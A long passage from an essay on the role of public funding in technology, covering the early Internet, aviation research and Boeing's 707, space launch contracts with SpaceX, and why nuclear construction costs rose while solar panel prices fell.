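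There is a serious case that firms would have built a similar network without public research. In the mid-1980s hundreds of thousands of IBM employees used the company's own worldwide network for e-mail and files, and by the end of the decade IBM earned several billion dollars a year from network products. CompuServe sold online services to the public. Xerox developed Ethernet, which still connects computers within buildings, without direct government funding. Reason, a libertarian magazine, stresses the role of small dial-up bulletin boards, whose owners could turn them into Internet providers with little capital or training. Firms clearly saw that people would pay to connect computers, and cheaper chips would have made this easier in any case.

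These examples show that private companies would have built networks, but not that they would have built one open network. IBM's and Digital Equipment's systems used their own protocols, which helped keep customers from switching to a rival's machines. The National Research Council thinks the success of such systems reduced these companies' interest in the Internet. Even Ethernet drew on an ARPA-funded radio network in Hawaii, and the bulletin boards could connect to the Internet only because others had built it.

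MCI Mail and CompuServe sought links to the Internet in the late 1980s, and PSI and its rivals agreed to exchange traffic without any order from the government. A defender of the market could cite these cases to argue that customers would eventually have demanded connections between the private systems. But PSI and its rivals already shared a free protocol, and PSI had come out of a subsidised network. Without these advantages, the most likely result would have been a few large commercial services that exchanged e-mail and kept most other things to their own subscribers. They might have merged into something like the Internet later, perhaps after an antitrust case, but it is hard to see which company would have gained enough from an open network to pay for the first twenty years.

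## Jet airliners and space launch

The Wright brothers paid for the first successful aeroplane themselves, and the American government was slow to support aviation. According to Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the government spent about $435,000 on aviation between 1908 and 1913, slightly less than Brazil, while Germany spent $28 million. In 1915, as American entry into the First World War looked more likely, Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA).

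### Wind tunnels, wings and engine covers

NACA ran laboratories whose results both the military and aircraft makers could use. Its main tool was the wind tunnel, in which a fan blows air past a fixed model while instruments measure the forces on it. Engineers changed one feature of the model at a time and recorded the effect. Two Stanford professors tested propellers this way for NACA from 1916 to 1926. At NACA's own laboratory in Virginia, Max Munk built a tunnel filled with compressed air, which made tests on small models more accurate for full-sized aircraft. NACA then tested families of wing shapes, and designers could choose a shape that suited their aircraft.

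In the 1920s many aircraft had radial engines, whose cylinders stuck out into the wind to keep cool but created drag. Manufacturers and the armed services asked NACA for a cowling, or cover, that would reduce this drag without overheating the engine. NACA's wind tunnel tests predicted that its cowling would cut drag by 60 percent and raise speed by 14 percent. In February 1929 a Lockheed aircraft with the new cowling confirmed this by crossing the United States in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes. NACA's engineers had found the shape by trial and, as with Shockley's amplifier, the theory came later, when one of them worked it out in the late 1930s.

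All this cost about $25 million between 1915 and 1940. Aircraft makers had unstable incomes and could not have charged competitors for knowledge about wing shapes, so Arrow's argument for public research applies well here. The government also helped by buying transport. From 1930 the Post Office paid airlines for space reserved for mail, whether or not the mail filled it, which encouraged airlines to order larger aircraft and sell the spare room to passengers.

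Douglas Aircraft used its own money to develop the airliners that led to the DC-3 of 1935. The DC-3 combined the cowling with other improvements that engineers had already tested separately, and became the most successful airliner of its time. But airlines took only 803 of the 10,926 that Douglas had built by the end of the Second World War, and the military took the rest.

### The jet engine and the swept wing

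Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began work on jet engines with private money. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward with the exhaust, so it can work at speeds and heights where propellers lose efficiency. The aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel hired von Ohain, and their jet flew in August 1939. Britain's Air Ministry thought Whittle's idea too radical and supported it only after engine tests. A British jet flew in May 1941.

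NACA failed to recognize the jet engine's potential. A study it commissioned in 1923 concluded that jets would burn too much fuel, which was true at the 250 miles per hour the study considered but not at much higher speeds. The US Army learned of Britain's progress in 1941, obtained a Whittle engine and had General Electric build a version, without telling NACA. The agency's excellent wind tunnels for improving propeller aircraft may have made its staff slow to consider alternatives.

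In 1945 an American team that included a Boeing engineer found German test results for swept-back wings, which delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. Robert Jones of NACA had reached the same idea independently. Boeing changed the design of its planned B-47 bomber to use swept wings, and the Air Force ordered two prototypes at $10 million each. The B-47 also carried its engines in pods below the wings. Boeing used both features in its first jet airliner, the 707.

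### What Boeing risked on the 707

Boeing had little success with airliners after the war. Vella (1957) reported in *The selling of the 707* that it sold only 56 of its propeller-driven Stratocruisers and lost $13.5 million on them, although sales of a military version more than made up for the loss. Boeing asked the Air Force to pay for a jet tanker, which could refuel the new bombers without making them slow down, but the Air Force had no money for one. A bill in Congress to fund a prototype jet airliner also failed.

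In May 1952 Boeing's board approved $15 million for a prototype that could lead to both a tanker and an airliner. The cost later rose to $16 million, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dash 80*. Boeing built the prototype in a rented, walled-off part of a government-owned factory. Managers told employees to put the military design first whenever the two purposes conflicted.

The prototype flew in July 1954, while the Air Force was holding a contest for a jet tanker. Marcell's *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*, an Air Force history, recounts that the Air Force ordered 29 of Boeing's tankers before the contest ended. It then rated Lockheed's design higher, but that design existed only in drawings, and Boeing, which had a flying aircraft, won. Boeing eventually built 732 of the tankers, called the KC-135.

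The Air Force let Boeing use the basic design of the KC-135 tanker for airliners. The 707 went into production after the tanker, and a photograph in Boeing's *Wing Manufacturing Line for KC-135 and 707* shows one line making wings for both. Boeing's workers could therefore practise on tankers before they built airliners. But airlines wanted a wider cabin, so Boeing made the 707's body four inches wider than the tanker's. Pan American began flying the 707 across the Atlantic in October 1958.

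The amounts below show what the government and Boeing each paid. They cover different periods and purposes, so their sum is not the cost of the 707.

| Spending | Government | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| NACA's research, 1915–1940 | about $25 million | – |
| Two B-47 prototypes | $20 million | – |
| Plant and equipment at Boeing's B-47 factory in Wichita, 1952 | $34.9 million | $2.4 million |
| Prototype for the tanker and airliner | none directly | $16 million |
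| Investment in the 707, as reported in 1957 | – | about $185 million |

Ruttan repeats an estimate that the prototype cost Boeing only $3 million directly, because it could charge the rest to its Air Force contracts. This contradicts *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board*, in which the United States Tax Court found that neither the Air Force nor any airline paid for the prototype. The court also refused to let Boeing count the $1.7 million it spent in 1952 as a cost of military work. Its finding deserves more weight than the estimate because it had heard evidence about Boeing's accounts.

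Taxpayers may still have borne much of the cost indirectly. The tax authorities let Boeing deduct the spending at once, and Korean War taxes took up to 82 percent of a company's additional profits. At that rate, Boeing would have borne only about $3 million of a deductible $16 million, which may be where the estimate came from.

The prototype cost Boeing $16 million, spread over more than two years. This was about 28 percent of the company's net worth at the start of 1952, so the common claim that Boeing bet the company on the prototype is an exaggeration. AirlineRatings also points to Boeing's profit of $14 million and its backlog of $1.6 billion in orders. The larger risk came later, when Boeing put $185 million into the 707, $36 million more than its net worth in 1956. By then it had the tanker contract, and the Air Force had paid for most of its experience with large jets.

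### From missiles to the Shuttle

In space launch, the state was the only important customer for much longer. After the war the US Army brought over Wernher von Braun's German rocket team, which developed missiles in Alabama. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and one of the team's rockets launched the first American satellite the following January. The military gained a great deal from satellites (Ruttan 2005, *Military Procurement and Technology Development*). One spy satellite in August 1960 photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 spy flights together.

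Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958 and merged NACA into it. The new agency shifted research money from aircraft to space and gave more of the work to contractors. For the Apollo Moon landings, NASA engineers directed the design of the Saturn V rocket while companies built it, mostly under cost-plus contracts. American satellites flew on rockets derived from the Atlas, Thor and Titan missiles.

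The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, was supposed to make launches cheap by reusing the same spacecraft. NASA had planned for dozens of flights a year but never managed more than nine. It also offered commercial customers low prices, which left private rocket companies little chance to compete. After Challenger broke up in 1986, President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle. By then American manufacturers had been winding down their older rockets, and Europe's Ariane won much of the commercial business.

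In 1998 the Air Force gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each towards new rockets and expected commercial sales to cover much of the rest, but the sales did not come. In 2006 the companies combined their launch businesses as United Launch Alliance (ULA), which then had almost no competition for launching large military satellites. The Air Force paid ULA separately to keep its factories and launch sites ready, because the military could not let its only supplier fail.

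### How the contract changes incentives

Boeing's bomber contracts show how contract terms affect profit. Boeing built its early B-47s under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee. A later contract set a target cost and a fee of 8 percent of that target. Boeing kept 20 percent of any savings and paid 20 percent of any overrun until the total cost reached 125 percent of the target. It paid all costs above that level. The table applies the later terms to an invented project with a target cost of $100 million and compares them with two simpler contracts. Under all three, the company earns $8 million if it meets the target.

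| Actual cost | Profit under cost-plus | Profit on the B-47's later terms | Profit at a fixed price of $108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million |
| $100 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| $120 million | $8 million | $4 million | –$12 million |
| $130 million | $8 million | –$2 million | –$22 million |

A company on a cost-plus contract gains nothing by saving money, and higher costs may help it justify a larger fee next time. A fixed price gives it a reason to save, but works only if both sides know what the company will be building. Boeing made about 8,000 changes while building 510 B-47s, many of them at the Air Force's request. Under a fixed price, the two sides would have had to negotiate the price of each change.

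The average cost of a B-47 fell from $1.78 million under the cost-plus contract to $861,000 under the later one. The new terms may not have caused the drop, because the industry expected costs to fall by 20 percent with each doubling of output. At that rate, about three doublings would have halved the cost anyway.

### Commercial cargo and the Falcon 9

NASA tried a different arrangement in 2006 because it needed a way to supply the International Space Station after the Shuttle retired. Under Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), it paid companies fixed amounts for reaching agreed milestones, such as completing a design review or a test flight. This gave the companies cash during development without making NASA responsible for overruns. They had to find the rest of the money themselves, but they kept their designs and could sell launches to others.

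The first awards went to Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002. Kistler could not raise enough private money, so NASA ended their agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million, and later gave the remaining funds to Orbital Sciences. NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million towards the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo capsule, and SpaceX put in somewhat more.

The purchase that followed mattered at least as much. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money and had not yet flown the Falcon 9, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights from it for $1.6 billion. Dragon reached the station in May 2012.

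In 2011 NASA compared the Falcon 9's development cost with estimates from its cost model, which uses data from earlier space projects. The estimates were about $4 billion under NASA's usual methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, from which it reused some technology. NASA checked and accepted SpaceX's figures.

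The contract cannot explain the whole difference, since even the model's commercial estimate was more than four times the actual cost. SpaceX also made most parts itself, used the same basic engine on both stages and had a small staff. The $390 million does not include the help it had, such as decades of public research on rocket engines. The comparison covers only the first version of the rocket. SpaceX later spent much more to make the first stage reusable, first landing one in 2015 and flying one again in 2017.

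Other fixed-price projects have gone badly. In 2014 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to develop spacecraft for astronauts and fly them. SpaceX carried its first crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner did not carry a crew until 2024, and thrusters failed during that flight, so its two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner. The fixed price protected taxpayers from those losses, but NASA still lacked the second spacecraft it had wanted.

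### Depending on one company

SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025, about half of the world's attempts to reach orbit. Its share of the open market was smaller, because most of the flights carried satellites for its own Internet service, Starlink. But these flights give SpaceX practice and spread its fixed costs over more launches, which makes it harder for competitors to match its prices.

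In 2026 NASA still relied on SpaceX's Dragon to take crews to the space station from American soil. It had cut its order for Boeing's Starliner flights from six to four and decided that the next one would carry only cargo. The competing Cygnus cargo ship had also been flying on SpaceX's Falcon 9, because its own rocket depended on Russian and Ukrainian parts. NASA has its own large rocket for Moon missions, the Space Launch System, but in 2022 its inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems.

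The Pentagon has more choice. In April 2025 the Space Force expected to pay SpaceX $5.9 billion for 28 of its 54 most demanding launches over five years. ULA was to get 19 and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, seven. But the military has also moved several navigation satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9 because ULA's new Vulcan rocket was late.

The risk became clear in June 2025, when President Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts during a quarrel with Musk. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin taking Dragon out of service, then withdrew the threat within hours. Leung argues that governments now rely on companies whose aims are mainly commercial, and the quarrel was an unusually direct example. The government also has power over SpaceX, because it is a large customer, owns the company's main launch sites and licenses its flights. It could probably force SpaceX to honour urgent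 military orders, but it could not quickly replace Dragon.

The United States previously relied on Russia for some of its access to space. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA bought seats on Russian spacecraft for nine years, and ULA's Atlas V used Russian engines. Relying on an American company is safer than that. A second supplier raises the cost per launch, but without one the government has little protection against a technical failure at SpaceX or a dispute with its owner.

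### Would these technologies have come without the military?

Ruttan argues that military research and purchases were a major source of the technologies behind much of American industry. In his view, without them commercial aircraft would have developed more slowly between the wars, and the advances in the 707 and 747 would have come much later. He leaves open whether an aircraft like the DC-3 would have appeared in the 1930s anyway.

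The 707 is weaker evidence than it first appears that jet airliners would have arrived much later without Boeing's tanker contract. Britain's de Havilland Comet, designed as an airliner, entered service in 1952, six years before the 707. Metal fatigue destroyed some of the early Comets, but the company had shown that airlines would buy jets. Douglas announced its own jet, the DC-8, in 1955 without a tanker contract, and airlines began flying it in September 1959, about eleven months after the 707. The tanker contract may have affected which company led the market more than whether jet airliners appeared. But both competitors also benefited from military work. The Comet's engines came from a line developed for fighters, and Douglas had built about 275 B-47 bombers after the Air Force made Boeing share its drawings and methods.

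It is hard to test how much later jets would have arrived without public support. Ruttan relies on historical narrative and chooses technologies that succeeded, so his cases cannot show how often military spending failed to produce a useful technology. War also held back civilian work. Boeing stopped making its pressurised Stratoliner after about ten aircraft because it had to build bombers. Critics of Cold War spending argued that defence projects took engineers away from commercial ones.

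Accounts of a technology's origins depend on how far back they go. In the 1960s, a Defense Department study called HINDSIGHT examined about twenty years of research behind twenty weapons systems and found that military needs had motivated most of it. Studies for the National Science Foundation went further back and gave more credit to science with no military purpose.

Ruttan's argument is more convincing for space launch. Bell Laboratories used its own money to develop a communications satellite, which flew in July 1962, so space launch had a private customer within five years of Sputnik. But the satellite went up on a rocket based on the Thor missile. Without missile programmes, a company would have had to pay to develop the rocket as well, before anyone knew whether a satellite could earn money.

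## Nuclear power and solar power compared

The first practical solar cell appeared in 1954, and the first American nuclear power station built for civilian use opened in 1957. Military programmes helped both technologies early on, and private companies later sold them. But reactors have become more expensive to build in many countries, while the price of a solar panel has fallen by more than 99.9 percent.

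### From the bomb to the power station

Nuclear power began as a state monopoly. Two German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), control of almost everything nuclear. According to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), only AEC facilities could produce or hold the materials that sustain a chain reaction. Information about atomic energy was secret unless the AEC released it, and nobody could patent a nuclear invention.

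Congress relaxed these rules in 1954. Companies could now own power stations under licence, see restricted research, and patent inventions unrelated to weapons. The AEC remained the only producer of nuclear fuel material.

The Navy supplied the reactor design. In 1950 it decided to power its first nuclear submarine with a reactor cooled by ordinary water, which engineers call light water to distinguish it from the heavy water used in some other reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team then adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier, according to Physics Today, and built a power station around it at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station was running in less than four years.

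Ruttan is probably right that nuclear power would have come much later without military spending, but his boldest claim, that it would not have developed at all, is harder to defend. The argument is that light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and only a weapons programme would have paid for the enrichment plants. But Britain and Canada built power reactors that ran on natural uranium, though these also owed a great deal to wartime bomb research. Physicists had also discovered fission in peacetime.

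### Did the Navy lock in the wrong reactor?

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light-water reactors came to dominate the market although people considered other designs better. The mechanism is increasing returns. Engineers learn from each reactor they build how to improve that type, so a design with an early lead attracts more orders and improves further, while its rivals stay untested. The Navy gave light water its lead by choosing it for submarines, where small size matters far more than cheap electricity.

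The AEC and its partners started more than twenty experimental reactors by 1970, cooled by sodium, gas, heavy water and organic liquids as well as light water. Several of the larger demonstration plants went badly. The sodium-cooled Fermi reactor in Michigan, for example, never entered commercial operation. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water reactors had proved the most economical and reliable.

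Light water had already had years of naval development, so Cowan could reply that the contest was unfair. But other countries gave the alternatives a longer trial. France abandoned its own gas-cooled reactors for an American light-water design around 1970, and Britain ordered a light-water reactor in the 1980s after decades of building gas-cooled ones. Canada kept its heavy-water design and made it work. The Navy's choice clearly settled which reactor most of the world would build, but there is little evidence that another type would have been cheaper.

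### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

The AEC offered utilities research, fuel and in some cases a government-owned reactor, but left open who would pay for a serious accident. A Westinghouse vice president told Congress that the company could not risk its "financial stability" for such a small project. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped the liability of a plant's owner and promised public money for damage above the cap.

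In 1963 General Electric sold a complete power station, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, at a fixed price. Westinghouse followed with similar offers. The two companies sold about fourteen plants this way, lost heavily on them, and stopped offering fixed prices in 1966. Utilities took the low prices as a guide to what reactors cost and ordered 44 more in the next year and a half, without a fixed price to protect them.

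By the time the first full-sized commercial plants opened, American utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, about seventy large reactors. Buyers of early integrated circuits could test a batch before ordering more, but a utility had to commit to a reactor years before anyone knew how the previous order had turned out.

### Construction costs in three countries

American reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. In three of the four standard designs that utilities built in quantity, the first plant was the cheapest. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, construction took 40 to 60 months for plants finished in the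 1960s and 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s.

France seemed to have ideal conditions for building nuclear reactors. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in series, managed their construction itself and faced little public opposition. It used a Westinghouse design under licence. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) estimates the costs of the successive series in 1998 francs.

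| Series | Years of construction | Reactors | Average building time | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 1971–1979 | 6 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 1974–1985 | 18 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 1976–1987 | 10 | 67 months | 6,500 |
| P4 | 1977–1986 | 8 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 1979–1993 | 12 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4 | 1984–1999 | 4 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler had to infer these costs from EDF's yearly spending. In 2012 the French state auditor published construction accounts, and *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to recalculate the trend. It found that costs rose by 3.76 percent a year, compared with 8.97 percent on Grubler's figures. It also found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same type.

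Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. This omission would make the French programme look too cheap overall, but it would change the trend only if the missing costs fell mainly on the later reactors, which the reply does not show. The milder increase therefore seems the safer estimate, though both sides agree that costs went up.

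South Korea is the main exception. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, and costs fell continuously only in South Korea. The country began with large imported reactors, so it skipped the experimental stage, and a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants.

Koomey and colleagues distrust the Korean figures because they come from the utility and nobody has audited them. They also complained that the data were secret, but Breakthrough, the research group where two of the study's researchers worked, has put them online. The lack of an audit remains a problem. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts in Korean reactors, so some of the savings may have come from weaker checks.

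All these figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, so they omit much of the cost of delay. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, borrowed in equal yearly amounts at 7 percent interest. If it takes five years to build, the owner owes about $5.7 billion when it opens. If it takes twelve years, the owner owes about $7.5 billion.

### Regulation, design changes or lost skills

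American nuclear power was in trouble before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although the usual explanation for the American increase is safety regulation, especially after the accident. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the oil embargo of 1973, so utilities needed fewer plants. Regulators also required changes to plants already under construction, and workers had to tear out and redo finished work.

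Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the causes. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase for one common design came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings. They also studied the containment building, the concrete and steel shell around the reactor, and attribute roughly 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety checks that interfered with work on site. They attribute about another 30 percent to changes from research and development, including a steel shell five times as thick, and most of the rest to less efficient construction. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

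This division is rough. The containment's direct costs are only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, and some of the poor site work probably resulted indirectly from changing rules. Still, France is good evidence that regulation was not the whole problem, because its costs rose while its rules stayed fairly stable. Grubler blames the design changes. EDF wanted larger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted a wholly French design, the N4. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque give safety more weight, since the French reactors with better safety records also cost more.

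About half of the American utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they learned to another. Earlier American studies, reviewed by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, found that costs fell with experience only when utilities managed construction themselves, possibly because outside builders worked under cost-plus contracts and had little reason to pass on savings.

Builders then lost skills during long gaps between projects. At Vogtle in Georgia, the first new American plant in a generation, and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The two Vogtle reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. France had a similar experience at Flamanville, where EDF began building a reactor in 2007 and connected it to the grid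 only in December 2024.

*Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025) finds that nuclear construction costs in China have halved since 2000, and credits standard designs, domestic suppliers and steady policy. Costs therefore need not rise, but preventing it seems to require a builder that repeats the same design for decades under stable rules. Few private electricity markets offer those conditions.

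### What stayed in state hands

American firms took over building and running nuclear power stations, but the government kept the parts of the business that markets handled badly. Until the 1990s it owned the plants that enrich uranium, because the same equipment can make material for bombs. It also licenses reactors for safety. Congress took that job from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the commission had been promoting the industry it regulated.

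The government also carries the risk of a very large accident. Such accidents have been too rare for insurers to calculate a premium, so estimates of what this protection is worth vary widely. The lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues cite is about $14 billion up to 2005, slightly more than the AEC's known spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Another exceeds $200 billion. The federal government also promised to take the used fuel, which stays dangerous for far longer than any company can expect to exist, but it has never opened a permanent storage site. The French state went further and bought out EDF's remaining private shareholders in 2023.

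### Solar cells for satellites and buoys

Bell Laboratories developed the solar cell with its own money, as it had the transistor. Its engineer Daryl Chapin wanted to power telephone equipment in hot, damp places where batteries failed. In 1954 Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson made a silicon cell that turned about 6 percent of the sunlight falling on it into electricity. Chapin estimated that a one-watt cell cost $286 in 1956, so supplying an ordinary house would have cost well over a million dollars.

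Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) follows the technology from there through a succession of countries, none of which supported it throughout. The first real market was satellites, whose builders would accept almost any price. Vanguard 1, which the US Navy launched in 1958, carried one transmitter powered by a battery and another powered by solar cells. The battery ran out within months, while the solar-powered transmitter worked until 1964.

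Satellites needed light, reliable solar cells, and manufacturers had little reason to make cheap ones. In the early 1970s a company financed by the oil firm Exxon began using lower-grade silicon and simpler packaging, and cut the price from about $100 a watt to $20. It sold panels for navigation buoys and oil platforms, where the alternative was sending a boat with new batteries.

After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government set out to make solar power cheap enough for ordinary use. From 1975 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California bought panels from several companies in successive rounds. The laboratory set tougher specifications each round, tested the panels and told the makers why they had failed. It bought only about half a megawatt in total, but firms learned from the programme how to make panels that could survive outdoors for many years. The programme aimed for a price of 50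 cents a watt by 1986, in 1975 dollars. The Reagan administration then cut the solar budget heavily, and the industry reached the target price, adjusted for inflation, more than twenty years late.

### Japan's roofs and Germany's guaranteed prices

Japan began a solar research programme in 1974, and its electronics companies found an early market in pocket calculators. In 1994 the government started paying households up to half the cost of a rooftop system, then lowered the subsidy year by year and ended it in 2005. Over that time the price of an installed system fell by about two-thirds. Sharp, Kyocera and Sanyo became some of the world's largest producers.

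Germany instead guaranteed the price of solar electricity, a policy known as a feed-in tariff. A law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years and let them spread the cost over everyone's electricity bills. A one-kilowatt system produces roughly 900 kilowatt-hours a year in Germany, so it would earn about €455 a year, or €9,100 over the twenty years. Such a system cost around €7,000 at the time. This left little profit after interest, but banks would lend against the income because it was so predictable.

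Under the law, owners were paid only for the electricity their systems delivered, so officials did not have to choose a company or a design. The guaranteed price for new systems fell each year, which pressed manufacturers to keep cutting costs. The weakness of such a tariff is that officials have to guess how fast costs will fall. After 2008 panel prices dropped much faster than the tariff, and Germans rushed to install about 7.5 gigawatts a year from 2010 to 2012. German electricity customers took on commitments of more than €100 billion. Spain made a similar mistake, then cut payments to existing owners, breaking the price guarantee that such tariffs depend on.

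Britain has since guaranteed EDF an inflation-linked price for 35 years for electricity from the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. The guarantee persuaded EDF to build the plant, but by 2024 the company's cost estimate had risen from £18 billion to between £31 billion and £35 billion in 2015 prices. A guaranteed price gives producers a reason to cut costs, but it can't make a reactor easier to build.

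### German demand and Chinese factories

German demand for solar panels led firms to build factories in China. Shi Zhengrong, who had studied solar cells in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001 with money from investors connected to Wuxi's city government. Chinese firms bought much of their equipment from Germany, the United States and elsewhere, and exported nearly all their early output. Suntech raised about $400 million on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005. Chinese state banks and local governments supported expansion on a much larger scale after the 2008 financial crisis.

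Prices below are approximate, in the money of the time. The first two are for cells alone and the rest for finished panels.

| Year | Main source of demand | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Almost none | $286 |
| About 1970 | Satellites | $100 |
| 1973 | Buoys, oil platforms, remote equipment | $20 |
| 1980 | US government programmes and remote users | $10 |
| Mid-1990s | Japanese roofs | $4 |
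| 2008 | Germany and Spain | $4 |
| 2012 | Europe, then China itself | Less than $1 |
| 2024 | China and most other countries | About $0.10 |

The price of solar panels hardly changed between the mid-1990s and 2008, despite growing sales, because demand grew faster than the supply of purified silicon. It then fell sharply as new silicon plants and Chinese panel factories opened.

The countries that paid for solar power's development therefore did not end up with most of the industry. Americans funded much of the research, and Japanese taxpayers and German electricity customers paid for the early mass market. Q-Cells of Germany, the world's largest cell maker a few years earlier, became insolvent in 2012. By 2022 China had more than 80 percent of world capacity at every main stage of panel production. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, very little of the benefit stayed in the country that paid. Germany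 got cheaper panels, but so did countries that had contributed nothing. The tariff was therefore a poor industrial policy, though it may have been a very good climate policy.

Chinese producers have also struggled financially. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013, and the largest manufacturers lost billions of dollars in 2024 because they had built far more capacity than they could use. The ten-cent price is partly a result of this glut and of cheap coal power, and the US government says that some of the silicon was produced with forced labour in Xinjiang. In January 2026 China announced that it would end a tax rebate on panel exports that April, so prices may rise.

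### Research, scale and learning

Nemet attributed 43 percent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30 percent to more efficient panels and 12 percent to cheaper silicon. He found that production experience explained little of the fall. The efficiency gains came mostly from laboratories, and much of the cheaper silicon came from the chip industry.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), who also worked on the nuclear study by Eash-Gates and colleagues, applied a similar method to solar panels from 1980 to 2012. Public and private research together contributed most to the fall in cost. After 2001 economies of scale became almost as important, and learning by doing mattered less than either. They credited about 60 percent of the total fall to policies that enlarged the market, because companies build big factories and pay for research only when they expect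 to sell the results.

That last figure depends heavily on judgement, since nobody can observe how much research firms would have done in a smaller market. But it suggests that the old debate over whether to fund research or subsidise demand is partly mistaken. The American programmes of the 1970s improved panels without a large market, but prices stayed too high for most uses. German subsidies in 1975 would have bought very expensive panels that might not have lasted twenty years.

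### Why the costs went in opposite directions

The most important difference is probably the size of the product. A large reactor produces about a gigawatt. Matching that capacity takes 2.5 million 400-watt panels, and matching the reactor's yearly output takes several times as many, because the sun does not always shine. A panel manufacturer can change one step in its factory, see the result within weeks and apply what it learns to the next million panels. The world has built only about 650 power reactors in seventy years, in dozens of designs. Koomey and colleagues distinguish the savings from making each unit larger, which reactor builders pursued, from the savings from making more units, which have proved far greater.

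Most of a reactor's cost also comes from work on site, where the ground, the workforce and the inspectors differ each time. Solar power has the same problem on a smaller scale. A rooftop system costs an American household several times as much as the panels alone, mainly because of labour, sales and permits, while Australians pay much less for similar equipment. These local costs have fallen more slowly than the price of panels.

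Nuclear reactors are regulated more strictly than solar panels because their failures are more dangerous. A reactor fault can force a city to evacuate, so a regulator that learns of a new hazard has good reason to demand changes, even halfway through construction. Solar manufacturers can try cheaper methods and accept some failures, because a faulty panel loses its owner only a little electricity.

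The buyers also differed. At every stage, solar firms could find customers who would pay the current price, first for satellites, then for buoys, calculators and subsidised roofs. Reactor makers sold first to the Navy and then had to compete directly with coal. Utilities could usually pass their costs on to customers, which made them less careful buyers.

The comparison understates the cost of a reliable electricity supply from solar power. The price of a panel excludes land, installation and the batteries or other power stations that a grid needs after dark, while a reactor runs day and night.

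### Reactors for data centres

Technology companies have become interested in reactors because they need power at all hours. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is bringing back into service. Amazon and Google are backing small reactors for their data centres, as a discussion at Harvard's Belfer Center notes. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035 from existing plants and new reactors. In October 2025 the US government agreed with Westinghouse's owners to support at least $80 billion worth of Westinghouse reactors.

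Most of these agreements are promises to buy electricity or options on future plants, and reopening an old reactor does not show what a new one would cost. China is still doing much more of the building. According to McKinsey, it accounts for half of recent grid connections.

Developers of small reactors are trying to copy what worked for solar panels by moving construction into factories. The evidence so far is discouraging. Westinghouse used prefabricated modules at Vogtle, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found no gain in overall productivity, perhaps because crews lacked training and the modules needed extra checks. In 2023 a group of utilities in the western United States cancelled a plan for six small reactors after the expected price of their power rose by more than half.

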